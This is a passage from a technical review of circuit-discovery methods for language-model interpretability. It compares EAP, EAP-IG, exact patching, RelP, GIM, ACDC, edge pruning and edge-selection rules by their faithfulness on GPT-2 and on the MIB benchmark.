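They scored every edge of GPT-2 small with EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching. Patching scores contain no approximation error, so circuits built from them show how well a perfect estimate of single-edge effects would do. They also ran EAP-IG and patching with KL divergence in place of the task metric. From each set of scores, they used a greedy search to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 on tasks where none of the smaller circuits was faithful.

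On IOI, integrated gradients did not help. EAP and EAP-IG circuits both levelled off at a normalised faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from exact patching soon passed 0.8. A faithfulness of 0.6 corresponds to a logit difference of about 2.3, compared with 3.8 for the full model. The gap with exact patching appeared only when the scores came from the logit difference; with KL divergence, EAP-IG did not trail in this way.

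Exact patching also did better on Gender-Bias, but only for circuits of up to 500 edges. EAP and EAP-IG both reached a faithfulness above 0.8. A high score on this task can still reflect a weak preference, since a faithfulness of 0.8 corresponds to a logit difference of only 0.06, compared with 0.88 for the full model.

EAP-IG was clearly better than EAP on the other four tasks. Its lead on Greater-Than was about 0.1 for small circuits, the sizes that matter most for interpreting the circuit. On Capital-Country, the lead was at least 0.2 at every size, or about 2.6 in logit difference. Exact patching had no clear advantage on either task.

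The largest gaps between EAP and EAP-IG were on subject-verb agreement and hypernymy. EAP's circuits for subject-verb agreement recovered none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges, mainly because EAP scores the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0 too low. On hypernymy, the gap grew with circuit size. At 2,000 edges, the circuit from EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful, while EAP's recovered about half of the behaviour.

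The hypernymy result warrants some caution because neither circuit built from exact patching scores did as well. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG with KL divergence may have missed heads that lower performance on the task.

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, but they were not always good enough. In a later experiment, Hanna and colleagues needed, for each task, the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. These circuits always came from exact patching or EAP-IG with KL divergence, never from EAP or EAP-IG with the task metric.

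EAP-IG also did better than EAP on two larger models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, wherever there was a visible difference. Hypernymy was again the hardest task, but the total failure on subject-verb agreement did not recur. However, these tests used only 100 examples per task and left out the smallest circuits, where a missing edge does the most damage.

### Why overlap is no substitute

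Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well it recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues show that a circuit can pass this test and still fail to do the task. They found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, while the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

This can happen because overlap counts every node or edge equally. Suppose a behaviour depends on a chain of ten edges. A circuit with nine of them contains 90% of the true circuit but recovers none of the behaviour, because the signal stops at the missing edge. A circuit with all ten and 90 useless edges is fully faithful, although its Jaccard overlap with the true circuit is only 0.1. Node overlap is even more lenient, because a circuit can contain a node without the edges that feed it.

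The manual IOI circuit may make the problem worse. It consists of attention heads, and the role of the MLPs in it is unclear, so another circuit could include nearly all of its nodes and still lack MLPs that those heads depend on.

Overlap with the circuit found by exact patching can be misleading in the same way. For subject-verb agreement circuits of about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but was far less faithful. The overlap measure counted EAP's missing edge from the embeddings to MLP 0 as a single error.

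Researchers also use overlap to argue that a model handles two tasks with the same mechanism. To test this, Hanna and colleagues added two variants of Greater-Than and a task that asks for a country's capital, then ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Overlap and faithfulness across tasks were strongly correlated, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges, but much of that correlation comes from pairs of circuits that share almost nothing or almost everything.

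When two circuits overlapped moderately, the amount of overlap was a poor guide to how faithful each was on the other's task. The Capital-Country and hypernymy circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on hypernymy. A single overlap figure cannot predict both results. The hypernymy circuit is much larger, so it is more likely to contain what another task needs. The share of one circuit that the other contains does depend on direction, but it was not a reliable guide either.

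### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The tasks in that experiment were simple enough for GPT-2 small. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, tests circuits on harder tasks and newer models. Besides IOI, it includes addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt (MCQA), and grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which are split into an easy set and a challenge set.

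The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. GPT-2 small is used only for IOI because it answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and a circuit is of little interest if the model cannot do the task. Llama is the only model used for arithmetic because Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits. This gives 11 combinations of model and task.

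MIB specifies the corrupted prompt for every example. This prompt introduces a third name in IOI, uses other numbers in arithmetic, and can change the order of the answers or the symbols that label them in the multiple-choice tasks. Mueller and colleagues compared three replacements for an edge's clean signal when computing EAP scores: the corrupted activation, the mean over the dataset, and an "optimal" vector, which is a fixed vector for each component, trained to harm the model's predictions as little as possible when substituted. They tested the finished circuits with corrupted activations, whichever replacement produced the scores.

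CPR and CMD are measured on different circuits. The CPR circuit consists of the edges that appear to help most, while the CMD circuit consists of the edges with the largest absolute scores. A method must therefore get the signs of its scores right to do well on CPR, but the signs don't affect which edges are chosen for CMD.

Mueller and colleagues note that faithfulness has no clear lower or upper bound, so they added a fifth model whose circuit is known. This InterpBench model has six layers with four heads each and was trained to perform IOI through a specified circuit. They can therefore score a ranking of edges by the area under the ROC curve.

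The table gives unweighted means of the published CPR and CMD scores over the 11 combinations, along with the InterpBench scores. Every method uses corrupted activations unless marked otherwise.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) | InterpBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Node attribution patching with IG | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
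| EAP, dataset mean | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

On average, EAP found better circuits with corrupted activations than with the dataset mean. Optimal vectors were tested on three combinations and had a higher (worse) CMD than corrupted activations on all three. Part of this advantage for corrupted activations may come from the test, which replaces signals in the same way as the scoring. On InterpBench, which compares results with a known circuit, the mean and optimal versions scored slightly higher than the corrupted version.

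Node-level circuits did much worse on average because MIB measures circuit size by counting all of a node's outgoing edges, including those the task doesn't need. To reduce this penalty, the node-level methods score each component of a node's output vector separately, and each component counts as a fraction of the node's edges. These methods still did well in some cases, such as multiple-choice questions with Llama, where node attribution patching with IG had a CPR of 1.87 and EAP-IG (inputs) had 1.05.

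### Exact patching and learned masks

Two slower methods, exact patching of every edge and uniform gradient sampling (UGS), were practical on only three of the combinations. UGS learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent, penalising both the number of edges kept and any change in the model's output. It tests many edges together, but it needs too much memory for the larger models. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

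| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| UGS | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.20 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |

Exact patching was best on GPT-2 small but poor on Qwen by CMD. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor result may be due to the small number of examples or the limits of testing edges one at a time.

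Its InterpBench score of 0.28 is stranger because it is below chance. Noise from a small sample would push the score towards 0.5, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain it. The ranking still contains information, since reversing it would score 0.72. InterpBench is one small model trained on one task, so choosing a method on that score alone would be risky.

UGS reached a CPR close to 1 on IOI in both models, consistent with its training objective of preserving the model's output. That objective doesn't reward leaving out edges that lower performance.

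### Where EAP-IG beats EAP

EAP-IG (inputs) has a higher CPR than EAP on all 11 combinations of model and task. The largest lead is for IOI on Gemma (3.20 to 1.29), and the smallest is for the multiple-choice questions on Llama (1.05 to 1.00). EAP scores 0.26 for IOI on Qwen, which is no better than random.

A CPR of 3.20 means that the circuits' logit difference, measured from the corrupted score, was on average more than three times the full model's. The circuits do not reproduce the model, because they leave out the edges that lower its logit difference. The result is therefore good evidence that EAP-IG separates helpful edges from harmful ones, which plain EAP does less well, but it is little evidence of whether the circuits behave like the model.

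CMD tests that more directly, and on this measure EAP-IG (inputs) has almost no advantage. It has the lower CMD on four combinations, EAP has the lower on three, and they tie on four. Most of the difference between their averages comes from Qwen on IOI, where EAP-IG (inputs) scores 0.02 and EAP scores 0.15. Without that combination, EAP's average would be slightly lower than that of EAP-IG (inputs), at 0.068 compared with 0.073.

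This need not contradict the large differences on GPT-2 small, because CMD gives little weight to small circuits, and Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of at most 1,000 edges on most tasks, about 3% of the model's edges. EAP and exact patching have CMDs of 0.03 and 0.02 on IOI, although the earlier experiment showed a large difference between them.

Llama is the largest model in the benchmark, and it is where plain EAP looks strongest by CMD:

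| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

EAP found more faithful circuits than both versions of EAP-IG on the multiple-choice questions and on ARC Challenge. EAP-IG (activations) did especially badly on the two science sets, despite using the most compute. Integrating along a path therefore did not reliably improve faithfulness on these tasks.

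These scores come from MIB's public test set, and the order changes on the private one, for which Mueller and colleagues also published results. On the private set, EAP's CMD on ARC Easy rises to 0.20, while that of EAP-IG (inputs) falls to 0.10. EAP still leads by 0.02 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.03 on ARC Challenge, but its average over the five tasks becomes 0.11, compared with 0.10 for EAP-IG (inputs). The multiple-choice test sets contain only 50 questions each, so differences of a few hundredths on them mean little.

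On one task, ARC Challenge, the CPR of EAP-IG (inputs) also fell sharply, from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private set, where random scores gave 0.25. The method's CMD was 0.22 on both sets. The private result leaves little evidence that the method's signed ranking works on this task.

### RelP: freezing the nonlinear parts

Two newer methods keep EAP's formula and, like EAP, need two forward passes and one backward pass, but they change the rules of the backward pass. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among their inputs. In the backward pass, it treats attention weights, the scaling factor in layer normalisation and the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function as constants.

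This can replace integration for the saturated edge. The metric M = min(2z, 1) equals z times the ratio M/z. If the backward pass holds this ratio at its clean value of 1, the slope is 1 instead of 0, and the score is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, which is correct and requires no intermediate points.

The answer is exact only because the corrupted value is zero. The frozen ratio is the slope of a line from the origin to the clean point, whereas IG uses the average slope between the clean and corrupted values. If the corrupted value is 0.25, the true score is −0.5 but RelP gives −0.75. If it is 0.5, the true score is 0 but RelP gives −0.5. Arora and colleagues prove that RelP satisfies the completeness axiom, provided the gradient is halved where a gated MLP multiplies two signals. Their proof also uses a baseline of zero, and a matched prompt rarely sets an activation to zero.

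The score also depends on the prompt at which the ratio is frozen. Jafari and colleagues use the clean prompt, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the corrupted one. In the example with a corrupted value of 0.25, freezing the ratio at the corrupted prompt would give a ratio of 2 and a score of −1.5.

Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching of nodes on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. RelP improved on attribution patching most for the residual stream and the MLPs, and less for attention outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits of sparse features found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with ten steps of integrated gradients.

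Freezing the attention weights gives every edge into a query or key a score of zero, because queries and keys affect the output only through those weights and so receive no gradient. In GPT-2 small, this applies to 20,880 of the 32,491 edges, including some that matter for IOI. Edin and colleagues object that an earlier method with the same rule discards information that may be crucial.

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on MIB, using Llama and reporting CMD only. They describe it as the best-performing attribution method on the benchmark, with the best score on three tasks and the second-best on two. Two of the three best scores are ties, however, and plain EAP's average is just as low:

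| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Before rounding to two decimals, EAP's mean is 0.080 and RelP's is 0.084. The comparison also slightly favours RelP, because its reported results come from the better of two variants, one substituting RelP's backward pass into EAP and the other into EAP-IG. Still, RelP matches or beats EAP-IG (inputs) on every task except ARC Easy.

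The evidence for RelP is stronger for smaller units. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons chosen by RelP gave nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement in Llama. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten backward passes instead of one.

### GIM: scoring parts that change together

Edin and colleagues use a flattened softmax to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together. This is one part of their gradient interaction modifications (GIM), which also hold the layer normalisation factor constant in the backward pass and halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals.

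Flattening helps with redundant tokens, as in the earlier example of three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. If their attention scores are 6, 6 and 0, the gradient for the first score is only about 0.0006. GIM divides all the scores by 2 before computing the gradient, which gives the third token more weight, and the same formula then gives about 0.012. The first two tokens are still redundant, but the gradients for their scores are no longer so close to zero.

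Halving the gradient serves the same aim. In the earlier query-key example, EAP scored each of the two edges −180, so their total was twice the effect of corrupting both. With the halved gradient, each edge scores −90 and the total matches that effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is crude, because a component may affect the query much more than the key. They also assume that any upstream change affects all the interacting attention scores, which will sometimes be false.

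On MIB, GIM had a higher CPR than EAP-IG (inputs) for every combination of model and task, averaging 2.13 compared with 1.56. Its biggest lead was for Qwen on multiple-choice questions, where it scored 2.47 compared with 1.16. But exact patching scored higher than GIM on IOI in GPT-2 small, with 2.30 compared with 2.24, while an ensemble from the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task scored 2.23. Node attribution patching with IG also scored higher than GIM for Llama on multiple-choice questions, with 1.87 compared with 1.65, but Edin and colleagues leave node-level methods out of their comparison.

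CMD shows no such improvement. GIM and EAP-IG (inputs) both average 0.07. On Llama, GIM scores 0.21 on the multiple-choice questions, 0.16 on ARC Easy and 0.17 on ARC Challenge, and its average of 0.11 is worse than EAP's or RelP's.

Edin and colleagues attribute the difference to how well GIM distinguishes helpful edges from harmful ones, which only CPR rewards. They also argue that CMD is flawed because it selects edges by absolute score. When a method correctly identifies a strongly harmful edge, that edge is therefore added early and lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

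Whether adding a harmful edge early raises CMD depends on the other edges. Suppose three edges contribute −3, +2.5 and +2.5 to a metric, so the full model scores 2. A method with accurate scores adds the −3 edge first, and its circuits have faithfulness −1.5, −0.25 and 1. A method that overlooks the harmful edge adds it last, which gives 1.25, 2.5 and 1. The second method is closer to 1 overall, as Edin and colleagues warn. But if the contributions are +4, −3 and +1, the accurate order gives 2, 0.5 and 1, while adding the harmful edge last gives 2, 2.5 and 1. In this case, the method that found the harmful edge has the better CMD. The objection is a reason to read CMD together with CPR, but it doesn't show that GIM's circuits are closer to the model than its CMD suggests.

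Edin and colleagues tested the three changes separately only when scoring input tokens, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to GIM's circuits. Like Arora and colleagues, they used the public test set, on which EAP outperformed EAP-IG for Llama. GIM's lead in CPR is large and consistent enough that a different sample of questions is unlikely to erase it, but EAP, EAP-IG (inputs), RelP and GIM differ so little in CMD that their order could easily change.

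## Choosing which scored edges to keep

EAP and its variants score every edge. A separate rule then determines which edges form the circuit, and two rules can produce very different circuits from the same scores.

Syed and colleagues sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top n. They select each edge independently, so they may keep an edge leaving a head but drop every edge entering it. In a faithfulness test, such a head receives only corrupted inputs, so keeping its outgoing edge has no effect. Keeping edges into a node with no outgoing edges also has no effect, because the node's output never reaches the rest of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues remove both kinds of node and repeat the process, since each removal can cut off another node. Pruning doesn't change the circuit's output, but it shows how many of the n edges had any effect.

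To waste fewer edges, Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output:

1. Start with the output node alone.
2. List every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the largest absolute score, together with its sender.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n edges, then prune.

Every node that this greedy search adds feeds something already in the circuit, so it has an outgoing edge, but it may still lack incoming edges. A search that ran forwards from the embeddings could instead leave nodes without outgoing edges.

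### Six edges and two rules

Suppose three nodes, A, B and C, each connect the input to the output, and the edges have these absolute scores:

| Node | Edge from input | Edge to output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The two rules then give different circuits:

| n | Top-n keeps | After pruning | Greedy search keeps | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A→output, input→B | nothing | A→output, C→output | nothing |
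| 3 | A→output, input→B, input→C | nothing | A→output, C→output, input→C | path through C |
| 4 | the same three and C→output | path through C | the same three and input→A | paths through A and C |

With three edges, top-n takes one from each path and completes none. Greedy search completes one path with three edges and two with four.

Greedy search can also overlook strong edges. The edge from the input to B has the second-highest score, but the search adds it last because it must first add the weak edge from B to the output. In a real model, this could happen to a node that slightly affects many later nodes. If the model is linear, such a node might have one incoming edge with a score of 0.8 and 16 outgoing edges with scores of 0.05 each.

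Hanna and colleagues report that greedy search finds more faithful circuits than top-n. Elimadi later applied both rules to the same EAP-IG scores for IOI. Greedy search increased the area under the faithfulness curve by 0.81, where the maximum area is about 10.4.

*MINAR* adds whole paths instead. It goes through the edges from highest to lowest score and, for each edge not yet in the circuit, adds the highest-scoring path from input to output that contains it. In the example, the first two paths go through A and B. Adding whole paths ensures that no node lacks incoming or outgoing edges. *MINAR* applied this rule to graph neural networks, where it recovered a theoretically predicted ten-parameter circuit for finding shortest paths.

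This rule might work less well for a transformer. Absolute scores are never negative, so adding a node to a path often raises the path's total score. In GPT-2 small, a path can pass through a head and an MLP in every layer, so one high-scoring edge could bring in up to 24 others.

### How EAP's circuits collapse on subject-verb agreement

Something similar to the small example happened to EAP on subject-verb agreement. EAP scores the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0 too low, and its circuits contained many heads with no incoming edges. When Hanna and colleagues pruned the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, nothing remained.

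The model's structure suggests how one missing edge could do so much damage. MLP 0 receives input only from the embeddings and the 12 heads in the first layer. If a circuit includes none of those 13 connections, pruning removes MLP 0, then any head whose only inputs in the circuit came from MLP 0, and then the nodes that depended on those heads.

Pruning left EAP's circuits somewhat smaller than EAP-IG's at the same nominal size. At a nominal size of 1,000 edges, 807 edges remained for EAP, 916 for EAP-IG, and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence.

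The collapse happened with both top-n and greedy selection, so better selection of this kind could not make up for the bad score. Adding whole paths would have prevented an empty circuit, because every path starts at the embeddings. This method might still have chosen the wrong route to the later heads, and nobody appears to have tried it on this task.

### Absolute and signed scores

Both rules can rank edges by how much they help instead of by absolute score. Suppose six edges contribute independently to a metric that is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one. Their contributions are +3, −2.5, −2, +1.5, +1.5 and +1.5. A circuit of three edges would then be:

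| Ranking | Contributions kept | Metric | Normalised faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | +3, −2.5, −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Most helpful first | +3, +1.5, +1.5 | 6 | 2 |

Neither circuit behaves like the model. The first does worse than the corrupted run, and the second performs twice as well as the full model because it leaves out everything that works against the right answer.

Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores so that their circuits also include harmful components, such as the negative name movers in IOI. This choice may lower the faithfulness of small circuits. In Elimadi's standard model, IOI circuits of up to 64 edges all had negative faithfulness, as low as −1.08, while the 1,000-edge circuit reached 0.87. Elimadi suspects that ranking by absolute score added harmful edges early, but did not test a signed ranking.

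### The 2025 shared task

Several researchers tried to improve the selection step in a 2025 competition run by BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. The competition used the MIB benchmark, which ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

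Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they chose edges. They had noticed that some scores changed sign between data samples. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of edges for IOI on GPT-2 small and 6.5% for multiple-choice questions on Qwen.

Their first change was a filter for unstable edges. They rescored every edge on τ = 10 bootstrap datasets and computed an interval around its mean score μ, where σ is the standard deviation across the datasets:

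μ ± 1.96 · σ/√τ

An edge stays only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on one side of zero. Since σ already estimates the uncertainty of a score averaged over the dataset, dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third as wide as the usual 95% interval, and the filter more lenient. An edge with a mean of 0.05 and a σ of 0.04 has an interval from 0.025 to 0.075, but without the division the interval would include zero. More resamples would narrow the interval further without adding new data.

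The second change reserves a share of the circuit for helpful edges and fills the rest by absolute score. In the six-edge example, a share of one half reserves 1.5 of the three places, rounded up to two. The chosen edges then contribute +3, +1.5 and −2.5, and the circuit's faithfulness is 0.67, closer to 1 than with either ranking above. The best share differs between models and tasks, so Nikankin and colleagues chose it using validation data.

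The third change replaces greedy search with integer linear programming (ILP), which finds the set of edges with the highest total score under two constraints. The circuit may have at most n edges, and every node in it except the input and output needs both an incoming and an outgoing edge. In the graph with nodes A, B and C, greedy search with four edges reaches a total score of 2.1, while ILP would choose the paths through A and B and reach 2.2.

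The gains were small on six combinations of model and task in the public test set. ILP with a reserved share of helpful edges improved CMD on four of them, but its average CMD was slightly worse than greedy search's, at 0.077 compared with 0.075. ILP with bootstrapping improved CPR on four and raised the average from 2.54 to 2.56. On validation data, bootstrapping alone raised CPR on all six combinations but worsened CMD on IOI in Qwen from 0.03 to 0.28. The bootstrapping filter removes edges permanently, which may prevent large circuits from matching the model.

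Nikankin and colleagues found that ILP achieved much higher total scores than greedy search without a similar gain in faithfulness. They conclude that the scores do not match the edges' true importance closely enough for an optimal selection to help much. Even exact scores might not be enough, because edges interact. ILP also becomes too slow on large graphs.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, changed the scores instead, averaging those from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. This worked better than taking each edge's highest or lowest score. They also used EAP-IG (inputs) to initialize edge pruning, a slower method described below, and then averaged the edge-pruning scores with the other three.

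The table shows the results on the private test set for the three combinations that both teams entered. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| ILP, reserved share and bootstrapping | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Average of three EAP methods | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
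| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Average of all four methods | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

The average of all four methods had or tied for the highest CPR on every combination, but no submission clearly improved CMD. The selection methods of Nikankin and colleagues did not beat plain EAP-IG on any of the three. These methods look stronger in Arad and colleagues' comparison because the EAP-IG scores printed there match those from the public test set. Against those scores, ILP appears to improve CPR on IOI in both models.

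The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of edges. On IOI, its method had a CPR of 2.24 for GPT-2 small but only 0.35 for Qwen, close to the CPR of random scores. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner overall. They did not compare running times, which matters because some of the methods take far more compute than EAP-IG.

### Cheap scores first, then a slower search

EAP scores can also narrow the field for a method that tests edges together. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, compared ACDC with greedy selection from EAP-IG scores on GPT-2 small, using 20 prompt pairs per task. The table gives the size of the circuit each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, measured by KL divergence:

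| Task | ACDC edges | ACDC forward passes | EAP-IG edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 4,155 | 100 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 |
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 9,599 | 2,000 |

ACDC's circuits were slightly smaller on the first two tasks and about a ninth to a fifth of the size on the other three. ACDC failed on a task about capital cities, where its best circuit reached only 0.72.

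ACDC's smaller circuits take much longer to find. For a single IOI prompt on GPT-2 Large, *Query Circuits* (2025) reports about 18,000 seconds for ACDC and less than 10 for EAP or EAP-IG. Since ACDC tests edges one by one, running it on only the top-scoring tenth of the edges should take roughly a tenth of the time.

Syed and colleagues recommend running ACDC after EAP because ACDC can remove edges whose importance EAP overestimates. They tested this combination only on the Docstring task, where it did better than EAP alone. They did not test it on GPT-2 small, where it would save more computation.

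Bhaskar and colleagues' edge pruning is another possible second stage. Like UGS, it learns a mask over all the edges by gradient descent. Each edge carries a mix of its own signal and the corrupted one, in proportions set by a mask value between 0 and 1. On IOI and Greater-Than, its circuits were considerably more faithful than those from ACDC or EAP, especially at small sizes.

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, use EAP to remove the lowest-scoring edges, then run edge pruning on the rest, with the EAP scores as starting values for the masks. They tested this hybrid attribution and pruning (HAP) framework on IOI in GPT-2 small, with circuits that leave out about 94% of the edges:

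| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 s |
| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 s |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 s |

HAP took 46% less time than edge pruning with little loss of accuracy, but it took about 400 times as long as EAP. The evidence comes from one task on one small model, and Gu and colleagues did not tune the first-stage threshold.

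Mondorf and colleagues keep every edge in the first stage and use the EAP-IG scores to initialize edge pruning. They rank the absolute scores within each layer and convert the ranks into each edge's starting probability of being kept. Training can then raise the probability of an edge that EAP-IG ranked too low. Because masks have no sign, Mondorf and colleagues take each edge's sign either from EAP-IG or from the gradient of a metric with respect to the trained masks.

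This warm start raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.75, but nearly all the gain came from GPT-2 small. That was also the only combination for which they took the signs from the new gradient, so better signs could explain part of the improvement. The running time understates the total compute because it leaves out the search for good training settings, which they ran separately for each model and task.

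### Edges that the first stage discards

The second stage cannot restore edges that the first stage removes. Gu and colleagues illustrate this problem with the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. EAP gives these heads low scores, so a strict cut-off loses some of them. HAP kept all four because its first stage used a lenient cut-off.

EAP is even more likely to filter out redundant edges. ACDC would keep one of the two interchangeable edges in the earlier example, but EAP scores both at zero, so filtering with EAP first may remove both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* reports a result that fits this concern, that adding edges found by patching in the opposite direction made EAP's circuits much more faithful but made little difference to those from ACDC or edge pruning. In the two-edge example, EAP-IG (inputs)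 or the clean-corrupted average would be a safer filter because both give each edge a nonzero score.

Selecting edges by EAP-IG score can still discard too many. Khadka used EAP-IG to reduce GPT-2 small to 3,000 candidate edges, about 9% of the total, then trained a reinforcement-learning agent to remove more. Choosing the same number of edges by score would have missed 30% to 50% of those in the agent's final circuits. Removing these lower-ranked edges made the circuits less faithful on nine of ten tasks.

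The number of candidates needed varies widely by task. With all 3,000 edges, faithfulness was 1.00 on gendered pronouns but between 0.85 and 0.92 on versions of the Docstring task. For induction, in which the model continues a sequence from earlier in the prompt, Khadka needed about 16,000 candidates, half of the model's edges, and left the task out.

A researcher can detect some of these losses by measuring the faithfulness of the whole candidate set before starting the second stage. Khadka chose 3,000 edges partly in this way. A low score means the filter has probably removed something important, although the second stage can still find a circuit that scores higher. On one logic task, the whole candidate set scored 0.92 and a circuit of 700 of its edges scored 0.94, possibly because the smaller circuit left out edges that moved the output away from the model's. A high score doesn't rule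 out missing backup edges, because the candidate set can reproduce the behaviour without them.
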